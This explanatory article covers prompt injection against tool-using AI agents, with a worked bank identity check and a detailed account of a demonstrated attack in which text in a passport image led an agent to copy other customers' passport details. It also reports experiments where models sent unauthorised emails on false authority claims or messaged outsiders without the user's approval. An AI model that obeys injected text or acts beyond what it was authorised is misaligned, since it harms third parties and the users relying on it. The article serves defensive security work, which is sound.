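# Prompt injection in AI agents with sensitive tools, and limits on what the agents may do

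## AI agents, their tools and prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which the input to an AI model makes it follow an attacker's aim instead of the task that its developer or user set. For example, an assistant that summarises a person's email may carry out an instruction contained in a message instead of summarising the message.

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. In a plain chat window, an injection usually produces a bad answer. Companies now connect the same models to mailboxes, customer databases and payment systems, where an injection can cause them to move data or money. The damage depends largely on what the surrounding software lets the model look at, change and start.

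### How an agent works

An AI agent is a language model in a software loop that lets it call tools and act on the results. A model on its own takes one input and gives one output. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that also keeps track of what has happened over many turns, carries out plans in several steps, and changes its surroundings through tools or messages to other agents.

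The model itself has no hands. It "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models. The work goes back and forth between the model and an ordinary program, the application:

1. The application sends the model the developer's instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools.
2. The model replies with finished text or with a tool call, which is a request that the application run a particular function. The call gives the tool's name and the values to use, such as a customer number.
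3. The application runs the function with whatever access the developer has given it.
4. The application sends the whole conversation back to the model, now with the tool's result at the end.
5. The cycle repeats until the model stops asking for tools.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle for the company's models. Some tools, such as web search, may run on the AI provider's servers, but their results are added to the conversation in the same way.

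Injected text usually enters the conversation through a tool's result. The result may be a stranger's email, a web page or the contents of a scanned document, and the model receives it in the same sequence of text as the developer's instructions. Current agents generally have to combine the two "into a unified input", as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) explains in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The sequence also carries labels. For example, OpenAI's format for its gpt-oss models gives every message a role, such as system, developer, user or assistant. But the labels are only more text in the model's input, and researchers disagree about how reliably training can make a model treat each message according to its label.

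Harm happens when the application runs the function. A model can output "approve this payment" any number of times, but no money moves until another program acts on that output. That program is ordinary code, and its author can write it to reject the request.

### Four kinds of system

Four sorts of workplace software show the range of what an injection might reach.

A copilot answers questions using company files. If an employee asks how much parental leave the firm gives, the copilot searches the staff handbook and related documents and writes an answer from the passages it finds. Anyone who can add or edit a file the copilot searches can put text into the model's input.

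A form-filling agent operates a web page on someone's behalf. To apply for a parking permit, for example, it opens the council's site, reads the labels on the form, types in the resident's name and address, and submits the form. The text it reads comes from the site's owner and from anyone whose content the site displays.

A document parser turns an image into data. Given a photograph of a passport, it returns the holder's name, date of birth, document number and expiry date in separate fields. The person who uploads the photograph controls everything in it.

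A decision assistant reads a file and recommends an outcome, such as whether a bank should accept or refuse an applicant. A staff member may then approve the recommendation. The applicant wrote much of the file.

The parser and the decision assistant do not have to be agents. Each can be a single call to a model with no tools, which greatly affects what an attacker can gain.

### Direct and indirect injection

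In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the malicious input into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the input in material that the agent reads while working, such as a document, email or web page, and may have no access to the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate writes an instruction into a CV, and the model treats it as part of the recruiter's request.

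An injected instruction in a passport also counts as indirect injection, even though the applicant uploads the passport personally. The bank's software examines the passport as evidence, and the applicant has no authority over the examination. Security writers call such material untrusted content, meaning anything the agent reads that someone without authority over the task wrote or could have altered.

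In September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was given text to translate and the text made it do something else. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Developers were building services on GPT-3 by joining their own instructions and a user's text into one string, and Willison saw that the user's text could override the developers' instructions.

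Early discussion of prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) argued that once an application fetches web pages or emails for the model, an outsider can remotely affect other people's sessions by planting text where the application is likely to find it. They introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications they had built on GPT-4. They also foresaw an assistant that reads incoming mail, has access to personal data and can send messages, all without a human in between. CAISI now uses "agent hijacking" for the form of indirect injection that leads an agent into harmful actions.

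### Permissions and the confused deputy

What an agent can do falls under three types of permission. Read permission covers what it may look at, such as one application or the whole customer database. Write permission covers what it may change. Trigger permission covers the processes it may start, such as an approval, an email or a payment. (In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, "trigger" has another meaning: a condition that sets the agent to work.)

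The types can overlap in practice. If a bank's payment system releases funds whenever a record's status changes to "approved", an agent with write access to the status field can trigger a payment, even if its listed permissions don't include making payments.

Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its current task needs. It has been a rule of computer security since the 1970s, but it is easy to break by accident. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mention a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They also imagine an agent that has write access to the whole file system so that it can install security updates. When someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and clear the firewall logs, it does both because its permissions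 allow it.

That agent is a confused deputy, a program with more authority than the attacker that is tricked into using that authority on the attacker's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging notes. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing records were lost.

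Every line of the compiler's code was correct when it was written. Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler held authority from two sources, the company and the user, and could not indicate which one it was using. Hardy proposed that each request carry its own authority, so that the user's file name would have come with only the user's rights.

An agent that reads a stranger's document is in much the same position as the compiler, with the added difficulty that a tool call contains a function's name and some values but does not show which passage in the conversation led the model to make it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A model reading an applicant's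 passport would then have no more power over the bank's systems than the applicant has.

### An identity check from upload to account opening

Banks and other financial firms must check who their customers are and what risks they pose, a duty known as "know your customer" or KYC. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describe a common sequence of steps for checking identity remotely with no staff present. The sequence does not depend on AI, but a firm could use a language model at nearly any step. Suppose that someone applies for a bank account by phone.

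The check begins with resolution, which establishes that the claimed identity belongs to one unique person among those the service deals with. The applicant, a stranger to the bank, supplies all of the input by photographing a passport and typing in an address, and a parser extracts the fields. The bank also needs to know whether this person is already a customer, which gives a developer a reason to let the software search other people's records. A fixed query that returns yes or no would be enough and would expose far less than general read access to the customer table, though general access is less work to set up.

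Next, in the validation step, the software confirms that the passport is genuine and compares the applicant's details with authoritative or credible sources. Some of the input comes from outside bodies that the applicant does not control, so it is hard for an applicant to talk their way through this step, provided that those bodies' answers reach the record unaltered.

Verification then confirms that the passport belongs to the applicant, commonly by comparing its portrait with a new photo of the applicant's face that the applicant supplies.

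NIST's guidelines don't cover whether a person is entitled to a service, so the bank makes that decision itself. An assistant reads the completed file and recommends acceptance or refusal. The file is now in the bank's database and looks like the bank's own data, but the name and address fields still contain whatever the parser took from the applicant.

The last step is enrolment, in which the bank creates the account, sends a notice to an address it has validated, and attaches a means of logging in. The input to this step is the decision, and the software needs real authority because it creates a customer.

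Under least privilege, the permissions might look like this:

| Step | Read | Write | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Uploaded images and form; a yes-or-no answer on existing customers | Fields of this application | A request for a clearer photograph |
| Validation | Fields of this application; replies from outside sources | A result for each field | Queries to a fixed list of sources |
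| Verification | Passport portrait and new photograph | A match result | Referral to a member of staff |
| Decision | Fields and results of this application | A recommendation | Nothing |
| Enrolment | The application and the final decision | One new customer record | The notice and the login credentials |

A single agent that handled the whole check would hold every permission in the table while it was reading the passport. Splitting the work between agents helps, but injected text can still pass from one step to the next, for example in a database field. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that an injection can remain in an agent's memory, spread to other agents and resurface in later decisions.

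The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An identity check meets neither condition because it involves handling passports and opening accounts.

### Why the same text can be harmless or serious

A passport image might contain an instruction to look up other customers' details. A parser with no tools cannot act on it. At worst, the parser puts nonsense in the name field, which the applicant could have typed anyway. If the model belongs to an agent that can query the customer database, the same instruction may lead to a tool call, and the application will run the query with the bank's access. The security company Trend Micro has demonstrated such an attack, in which a passport led an identity-check agent to read and write other customers' records.

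According to the Frontier Model Forum, an injection that achieves little against an agent with narrow permissions in a sealed-off environment could expose data or change systems if the agent can reach files and stored passwords. David C puts an upper limit on the damage by asking what the worst outcome would be if the attacker could use the tools directly. For the bank, that means considering what the applicant could do with each function the agent can call, such as searching the customer table, which most developers would not let an applicant do.

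An injected instruction can also do harm when the model has no tools. The recruiter's CV scorer may have none, but a candidate can still use an injected instruction to get an interview, because a person or another program acts on the score. An injected instruction is close to harmless only when the model has no tools and no person or program relies on its output for anything that matters to the attacker.

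This also limits a popular test of risk, the "lethal trifecta", which the Frontier Model Forum describes as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak secrets to an outsider, so one proposed safeguard is never to allow all three at once. The test works well for theft, as long as "communicate" includes writing to a record that the attacker can later open, but it does not cover wrongful approvals. A decision assistant that sees one application and cannot send anything to anyone may still recommend the wrong person for an account.

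## Arguments about whether a model can separate instructions from data

Limits on permissions would matter less if a model could reliably tell its developer's instructions from a stranger's text. Programmers found a dependable fix for SQL injection, a similar weakness in databases, but David C argues in an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that the fix does not carry over to language models. Other researchers argue that even a perfect separation would leave many attacks in place, because an attacker can mislead a model with false information that doesn't look like an instruction.

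### SQL injection and its cure

Programs use a language called SQL to give commands to databases. Suppose a bank's website lets a visitor type in a name and see an account balance. A careless programmer builds the command by joining a fixed phrase meaning "find the balance where the name is" to whatever the visitor typed. The database receives a single string and parses it only after the two parts have been joined. If the visitor's text contains SQL, the database may read it as part of the command and return every customer's balance.

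Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer sends the database a command with a blank where a user's name will go. The database parses the command and receives the name separately. In an example from the *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, an attacker types SQL into the blank and the database just searches for a user whose name is that entire string. No wording can get around this, because the database does not treat anything in the blank as a command.

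The method works only for values. When the visitor's choice affects the structure of the command, such as which table to search, OWASP advises programmers to match the choice against a fixed list of permitted options. An agent that picks its next tool after reading an email is closer to this case, since the email helps determine what the command will be.

### Why a model has no equivalent

A database handles commands and values differently, but a language model, as David C explains, only predicts the next token (a word or part of one). The recruiter's request and the candidate's CV reach the model as one sequence, and the model never settles the request before the CV arrives. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that ordinary language also has no grammar that reserves a place for commands. "Please confirm by Friday" might be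 an order to the assistant or a fact to include in a summary.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. Developers can try to detect injections, train models to prioritize the real instructions, or mark which text is data, but these methods all add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. Lists of forbidden phrases are especially weak because an attacker can always rephrase. David C therefore recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and not using a model where the remaining risk is intolerable. OpenAI takes a similar view, and Fortune (2025) quoted a company blog post calling prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

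A model that only predicts next tokens could still learn to predict that a good assistant ignores commands in a CV, but there would be no guarantee that it always did so. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) try to prove that no such guarantee is possible for models of the usual design.

Their proof starts from the way a model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The word "approve" gets the same numbers in a bank's instructions as in an applicant's letter. Later layers of the model mix in numbers from the surrounding words, which gives clues about where the text came from. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best possible detector working from those numbers has an error rate of

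error = ½ × (1 − TV)

Here TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text are. It is 0 if their numbers follow the same pattern and 1 if they never overlap. At 0.9, even the best detector is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and it can avoid errors entirely only at 1. Shared vocabulary keeps the distance below 1 for the first layer. Pant and colleagues assume the same is true for later layers. Measurements on one small Llama model support this assumption, since the two kinds of text separated partly but never completely.

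The next step in the argument is that decisions such as refusing a request or authorising a tool call should depend on what untrusted text means, not on how someone has encoded it. But the same meaning can be encoded in endless ways and training covers a finite number of them, so good behaviour in training cannot guarantee good behaviour on the encodings it leaves out.

That part of the proof holds, but its conclusion that the property must fail doesn't follow, because a model might also behave well on encodings it has never encountered. In the paper's tests, two small models refused the harmful request under all five attack techniques, although the wording of their replies changed. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives more practical grounds for the worry. It found that models infer who is speaking from how the text sounds, even when its role label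 indicates a different speaker.

Developers can also build the label into the numbers that represent each token (its embedding). In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotated the embedding of every token that the surrounding software had marked as data, so that a word in a document had different numbers from the same word in an instruction. The document's author cannot forge the mark because the software applies it. Averaged across several open models, the attack success rate (the share of test cases in which the output broke the original instruction) fell from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent on one benchmark and from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on another.

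Pant and colleagues cite this design as an early instance of the separation that their theorem calls for. Yet more than a quarter of the attacks on the first benchmark still worked. The rotation gives the model unforgeable information about where text came from, but the model can still follow the text. A parameterised query, by contrast, prevents the database from acting on the value as a command.

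### False claims that contain no instruction

Even a parameterised query does not stop an attacker from supplying a value they have no right to use. OWASP notes that an attacker can replace one legal value with another, such as a different customer's number. The database treats the number as data, as intended, and returns the wrong person's record.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) bases its argument on cases like an agent reading an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The correct response depends on whether that statement is true, even though the statement gives the agent no instruction. A defence that stopped the agent from relying on anything in the email would also make it ignore genuine approvals.

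To describe what can go wrong, they use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. According to the theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. A doctor may pass a diagnosis to a specialist, for example, but not to the patient's employer. Five parameters define each norm, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend them from sharing information to taking actions. Applied to the refund, with some details added for illustration, they look like this:

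| Parameter | Meaning for an agent | In the refund request | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who originated the request | The employee who travelled | Someone else wrote in the employee's name |
| Receiver | Who gets the result | The employee's bank account | The account belongs to another person |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are affected | The department that pays | The department sent nobody on the trip |
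| Information type | What action or transfer the request involves | Repayment of a train fare | The purchase was private |
| Transmission principle | The authority for the action | The department head's approval | The head never approved it |

Many older injections fit the same scheme, such as text that poses as a system message and so gives a false sender. The agent also has to judge whether the action is legitimate, and an attacker can try to influence that judgment even when all five parameters are correct. For example, an email might add that the employee will miss a rent payment unless the money arrives today, which, if true, is a good reason to hurry.

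### The impossibility argument, with one refund

Suppose the agent has only the email to go on. An employee may have written it, truthfully reporting that the head approved the refund, but an attacker could have written exactly the same words about a trip the head has never heard of.

The agent receives the same evidence whether the claim is true or false, so any rule it follows must give the same probability p of paying in both cases. It wrongly pays with probability p when the claim is false and wrongly refuses with probability 1 − p when the claim is true, so the two error rates always add up to 1. An agent that pays 90% of the time pays 90% of fraudulent requests and refuses 10% of honest ones. An agent that never pays stops all the fraud but also refuses every honest request.

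Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian present the argument informally and prove this trade-off in an appendix. A more intelligent model would still face it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) predicts that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering, meaning manipulation through plausible lies, better than a human employee. That may be right for lies that leave some trace in the evidence, but the lies considered here leave none.

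The argument depends on the agent having no way to check. Suppose the firm records approvals in an expenses system that only department heads can write to, and the application looks up each trip before it pays. The honest request has an entry and the false one doesn't, so the rule "pay only if there is a matching entry" avoids both errors.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this. Their theorem covers only situations that the agent cannot tell apart, and it does not prove that every deployment contains such situations. They also write that a trusted verifier would remove the ambiguity. They reply that an attacker can invent an unlimited range of contexts, while each kind of check covers only some of them.

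That reply is persuasive for a general assistant that handles any email its user might get. It is much weaker for a refund desk, which needs only a few facts and can require a record of each. If a department head approves a trip verbally, the refund waits until the head enters the approval, so an honest employee still gets the money, but later. This works only if attackers cannot write to the record and the software looks for it in a fixed place, not wherever the email points. The entry must also match the refund's amount and bank account, or an attacker could use a real approval for one refund to obtain another.

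Identity checks involve both verifiable and unverifiable claims. The bank can check its own log of waivers to verify a note in an applicant's file that a manager waived the second proof of address. No register can confirm how an applicant plans to use the account. The bank can still ask, but it should not approve an application based on that answer alone.

### Experiments with false authority

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian first tested whether existing detectors notice false claims of authority. They generated 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which either claimed an existing authority for the assistant to act, such as a company policy, or made a neutral request. Neither email contained the override language of older injections. They then ran two of Meta's detection models, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on all 8,400 emails.

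The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen email with a false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen email without one. A perfect detector scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. The low scores count less against these detectors because Meta built them to catch a different kind of attack, and they received the emails without the user's instructions. A careful reader could see that an email claimed permission, but could not tell from the email alone whether the user had given it. OpenAI similarly compares the task of filters on incoming text to detecting a lie, "often without necessary context".

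In the next test, a model acted as the email assistant and the user asked only for a summary. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B still replied to 54.0 per cent of the emails that contained a false claim and 49.8 per cent of those that didn't. The false claim made little difference, and the bigger failure was that the model replied at all. SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training against prompt injection, did worse, replying to 88.2 and 85.1 per cent respectively. Neither model sent anything when tested on 4,300 injections that people had written for an earlier public challenge. SecAlign's training may have suited older attacks and taught the model little about what its user had authorised.

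The highest figure comes from an adaptive attack, in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails to an assistant running on the same model and revised them when they failed. The researchers used 150 scenarios and allowed three runs of up to 15 attempts in each. The assistant sent an unauthorised email in 96.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.67 per cent for the original emails. Most of the successful emails made it look as if the user had given permission. The best of them also worked on three models from OpenAI and Google, 63.3 to 92.6 per cent of the time.

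The 96.7 per cent figure counts a scenario as a success for the attacker if any of up to 45 emails worked, although the first attempt alone succeeded 61.4 per cent of the time. The researchers had also told the assistant to act directly without asking the user whether to send, and they gave it no record to consult, so the experiment recreated the conditions of the impossibility argument. The success rate could be different for an assistant that had to show its user every outgoing message.

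Some failures involved no attacker and were easier to fix. In 100 further scenarios, a colleague's email combined a task the user had authorised with a message to an outsider that the user had not approved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65 per cent of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the user said that external messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12 per cent for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. The models had enough information to act correctly in these cases, so the errors were avoidable.

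### What formal proofs establish

A security proof can avoid the question of what happens inside the model by assuming that the model behaves as badly as possible. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) does this for attacks that steal information. The agents in its proofs follow a plan completed before they read any untrusted content. A monitor, which is ordinary software, allows or refuses each tool call. The attacker chooses the untrusted text and, within limits, how the model responds to it.

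An older standard called noninterference requires that nothing the attacker receives depends on the user's secrets. That is too strict for a useful agent, because an assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal something about its user's calendar. Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. A leak occurs when the attacker can tell two possible values of a secret apart. The real agent is "relatively secure" if the reference agent would also reveal every difference that the real agent reveals, perhaps in answer to another email.

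If an injection makes the assistant send out the calendar, the assistant counts as secure, because an honest meeting request would have produced the same calendar. If the injection makes it add a password reset code, it fails the test, because the reference agent never sends one.

In the main theorem, the monitor sets up a "fence" by permanently withdrawing every tool that an injection could call when the agent first reads untrusted content. Dongol proves that any plan is then relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that a schedule fixed in advance determines when the model obeys injections.

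Dongol also proved or refuted security for 25 small example agents, with every proof checked by the program Isabelle/HOL. Several of the results bear on common safeguards:

- If a user approves the sending of a reply in general, an injected message can use up the approval and carry private data. Approval of the exact text prevents this, though an attacker who can observe timing may still learn something.
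- A fence that goes up after the agent has read the email leaves a gap in which an injection can act.
- Marking untrusted text fails whatever the marking is, because the proof allows for a model that ignores it. This result concerns the worst possible model and gives no failure rate for a real one.

The theorems apply to a working system only if it meets seven conditions. A trusted program must carry out the plan, every tool call must pass through the monitor, and untrusted text must reach the model only after the monitor allows it. Refused calls must have no effect that the attacker can see, and the attacker must not be able to observe the monitor or the agent's internal steps. A new session must erase everything the model kept from untrusted text. The attacker must also be unable to write to sources that the plan trusts. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders would break this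 last condition.

These proofs do not cover the many agents whose model chooses each tool call as it goes along, because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent for comparison. They also do not cover the fraudulent refund, because paying the wrong person need not leak any information. An agent can be secure in this sense without being useful. A monitor that refuses every call passes the test, and a bank that kept untrusted data out of its customer search could not look up the name it had just read from a passport.

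### Frequency and damage

None of these proofs shows how often successful attacks will occur. The theorem from Pant and colleagues does not show how many attempts an attacker would need, or whether the attacker would ever succeed. In the refund argument, p is the chance of paying a false claim once one has arrived, and the argument does not specify how many will arrive. Dongol leaves probabilities out of scope.

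The damage depends on facts outside the theorems, such as whether software caps payments. A firm might receive ten false refund claims a year and pay them all, but if its payment software refuses any refund above £50, it loses at most £500. A second firm using the same model with no cap could lose £200,000 to a single false claim. OpenAI uses a similar example of a support agent that can give refunds. It assumes that customers will sometimes mislead the agent, and fixed software limits how much the agent can pay out.

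## A demonstration on a passport-checking agent

TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes an identity-check agent that, unlike a refund agent with capped payments, had no fixed limit on what it could access. Text in one applicant's passport image led it to hand over other customers' passport details. TrendAI is a brand of the security company Trend Micro. Its researcher Sean Park presented the attack at a San Francisco conference in March 2026. Park's team built the system as a proof of concept that copied the stages of a real passport check, and no real bank was involved.

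### From upload to confirmation

The system worked in five steps:

1. The customer uploads a passport image through a web page.
2. Text-recognition software turns the image into plain text and stores it.
3. An agent reads the text and picks out the fields, including name, date of birth, document number, nationality, expiry date and authority (the office that issued the passport).
4. The agent writes the fields into a database table of customers' passports.
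5. A web page shows the customer the new record and asks them to confirm it, as compliance rules require.

The agent ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's software for programming agents. It reached the database through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. The language model received only the text recognised from the image, with the attacker's instruction among the passport details. More accurate text recognition would not have helped, because the attack depended on the software reading the document correctly.

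When the researchers uploaded the crafted passport, the agent looked up other customers' recent passport records. It copied their details into the authority field of the attacker's record, and the confirmation page displayed that record to the attacker. TrendAI published a video of the attack and a log of the agent's tool calls.

The attacker did not need to pass the identity check, because the theft was complete by the time the confirmation page appeared. Rejecting the application later would not have prevented it. The system did not test whether the passport was genuine. Such a test might have blocked this particular image if the bank had run it before the agent read the text.

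Accounts of the attack differ on where the data went. Bulatov, in *KYC in the age of LLMs*, writes that the agent sent all the stored personal data to an external address. In TrendAI's own account, the details stayed in the bank's systems until the bank's own web page showed them to the attacker. Blocking the agent's outgoing connections could stop the attack Bulatov describes, but not the one TrendAI describes.

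TrendAI (2026), a short summary of the conference talk, also refers to "reading and writing data across different customer records". In the full account, the agent read other customers' records but wrote only to the attacker's. Its permissions would have let it alter the other records too.

### The privilege gap

The customer and the agent had very different powers over the same database. The last column of this table lists the powers that the task, as described, appears to need.

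| | Customer | Agent | Needed for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | The extracted fields of their own record | Every record in every table | The text of one passport and the record made from it |
| Write | Nothing directly; can only upload an image | Any field of any record | One new record |

TrendAI considers this gap, rather than the injection, the root cause. The agent was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it used the bank's authority to fulfill the applicant's request.

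Ordinary access rules can leave this gap open even when a developer sets them carefully. Many firms give each role in a system access to certain tables, but as Park points out in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, such rules don't control which rows an agent can touch. A passport-reading agent has a legitimate reason to use the passport table, so the rule lets it read everyone's passport. According to TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III*, the agent could not have copied anyone else's details if it had been limited to the current customer's rows.

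The choice of database made the gap harder to close. The team had used PostgreSQL, a database common in large systems, for its other demonstrations, but switched to SQLite here to show that the weakness was not specific to one product. SQLite has no user accounts, so a developer cannot use them to restrict an agent to certain rows. A bank whose database has accounts and row limits could close the gap by turning those limits on.

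The confirmation page also let the agent send text to the applicant, because the page displayed whatever the record contained. A security reviewer who looked only for tools that send email or open web addresses would have missed this.

### Why a fixed list of fields did not prevent the leak

The agent's instructions list the exact fields to fill in. Developers call such a list a schema, especially when it also specifies the type of value each field may hold. One would naturally expect an agent confined to a passport schema to produce only passport data.

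However, the schema described the finished record and did not restrict the queries the agent could make before filling it in. The agent then put the stolen details, another customer's name and document number, in the authority field, which was on the list. Because that field holds text, the record would have passed a check that every field was present and of the right type.

According to the talk's summary, documents can become a means of attack "even when guarded with strict schemas". The demonstration is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the schema was part of the prompt and there was no further check on the model's output before it reached the database. A few lines of ordinary code could have rejected an issuing authority that was too long or not on a list of known issuing offices.

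TrendAI recommends strict schemas in a design for handling support tickets. One agent may pass another only a ticket number and a priority of 1, 2 or 3, so it can't pass on a written instruction or a customer's name. How much a schema protects depends on what its least restrictive field accepts. A passport schema needs a surname field that accepts surnames from every country, and such a field will also accept a good deal of other text.

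### The 2,600 test runs

To find out how widely the attack worked, the team used software to generate 200 inputs and tested each on 13 models, for a total of 2,600 runs. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, according to Park. Most of the vendors had at least one model that fully or partially leaked data in response to at least one input. TrendAI names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as affected vendors.

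The written account gives no attack success rate, either overall or by model, vendor or input. It does not define a partial leak or separate partial leaks from full ones. A chart marks the outcome of each run, but TrendAI says it is meant to show breadth, not to rank models. The written result would be true whether a few of the runs leaked data or most of them did.

Park also overstates the result by describing the attack as "reproduced across 13 frontier models". Thirteen models were tested, but the text does not say how many of them leaked.

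The numbers also show that each input ran only once on each model. Language models can respond differently to the same text each time, so a single run cannot show whether a passport that worked once would work again. The team was looking for inputs with high success rates, not sampling what criminals submit. Even if the team had published a success rate, a bank could not use it to estimate what share of real attacks would succeed.

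Park argues that the exact rate hardly matters, because an attacker needs only one success and a model that refuses nine times out of ten still fails to stop the attack. That is right if attempts are easy to repeat and nobody notices the failures. An identity check can make attempts harder to repeat, for example by limiting how many passports one applicant may upload, although an attacker with many false identities could get round the limit.

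The team completed the runs by March 2026, so they do not cover models released since then. TrendAI expects the figures to change with each new model but the underlying pattern to stay the same. That prediction is safe for permissions, since a better model does not reduce what the agent is permitted to read in the database. It is still unknown how often newer models would follow the instruction.

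### What a constructed pipeline can show

The experiment shows that this failure can happen when an agent reads customer-supplied text and can read and write the whole customer database. It does not show how many firms run such a system. TrendAI acknowledges that whether a real identity check is exploitable depends on its permissions, validation and boundaries between components. Part III of the series calls its three test systems "three production environments", but at least one of them, the passport pipeline, was a proof of concept, as it was described earlier.

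TrendAI also argues that the same technique would work on energy bills, payslips, tax returns and forms for disputing transactions. The argument applies wherever the agent has the same permissions, but TrendAI reports no tests on those documents. It reports no test of the same agent with narrower permissions either, so the claim that the privilege gap caused the leak is based on reasoning about the system rather than on an experiment. That reasoning is strong, because an agent must be able to read a record to copy it.

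Trend Micro sells security products and benefits from alarm about AI agents. This is a reason to be careful with its broader statements, such as the claim in the title of Part I that the reader's AI agent is "already compromised". It is less of a reason to doubt the basic result, because one successful run is enough to show it.

### Replies from identity-check companies

The companies that replied also have products to sell. Konstantin Simonchik, head of data science at the identity-check provider Incode, stresses that the work was a research demonstration, not a breach of a live system. In *The New KYC Threat Model* (2026), he places the weak point between text recognition and the agent, a stage most identity systems were not built to defend. He thinks the most exposed systems are those that trust uploaded documents, attach an agent to the extraction step without isolating it, and give that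 agent broad access to databases or outside services.

Simonchik then promotes Incode's document-fraud detector, which the company says caught every fraudulent case in a controlled test, compared with 40 per cent for standard checks. Those figures measure fraud detection, not whether an agent would obey the text in a document that the detector let through.

Bulatov is the technology chief of OCR Studio, which sells text-recognition software for identity documents. He draws the more drastic conclusion that language models should never receive raw text from an applicant's documents. A conventional program that only copies fields would have been immune to this attack, because it cannot turn a sentence into a database query. But a firm can get much the same protection from a language model with no tools.

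Neither reply repeated the experiment. To do so, an independent team would need the full list of models and a definition of a partial leak. *PIBench* (Roelofs, Schmitt and Eber, 2026) does report a rate for every model in a related test on loan applications. It tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as lending agents and counted the defence as successful when the agent flagged a high-risk applicant and leaked no sensitive personal data. Without added protection, success rates ranged from 72.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 100 per cent for five models, four of them from OpenAI.

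Those rates cannot supply what is missing from TrendAI's results, because the lending test used different inputs and mostly concerned bad decisions. Its publisher, Taktile, also sells lending software that includes one of the defences tested. The two studies show how much the choice of test matters. OpenAI's models resisted almost everything in the lending test, but at least one leaked data in the passport test.

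### How banks describe their own agents

Goldman Sachs plans to use agents based on Anthropic's Claude to onboard new clients. In American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*, the bank's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, says the agents review documents, extract the names of people and companies, and determine whether the bank needs another document. Fixed rules handle routine cases, and people oversee the work. An analyst at the research firm Forrester adds that Claude is not the "system of record", meaning the bank's compliance platform still holds the authoritative data.

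In TrendAI's pipeline, by contrast, the agent wrote straight into the customer table. But the article does not specify what Goldman's agents can read, and the leak began with the agent reading data. Argenti also argues that people are easier to fool than software. That may be true of a good forgery, but if an applicant's passport contained instructions to copy out other customers' passport details, few clerks would follow them.

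Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* includes a ready-made design that banks can adapt, a "KYC screener" that reviews documents and prepares difficult cases for compliance staff. The version that runs on its own has separate permissions for each tool and a log of every tool call. Sardine, a fraud-prevention company, describes four steps: one component reads the documents, a second applies the firm's rules, a third checks names against sanctions lists and similar sources, and a fourth bundles whatever needs human attention.

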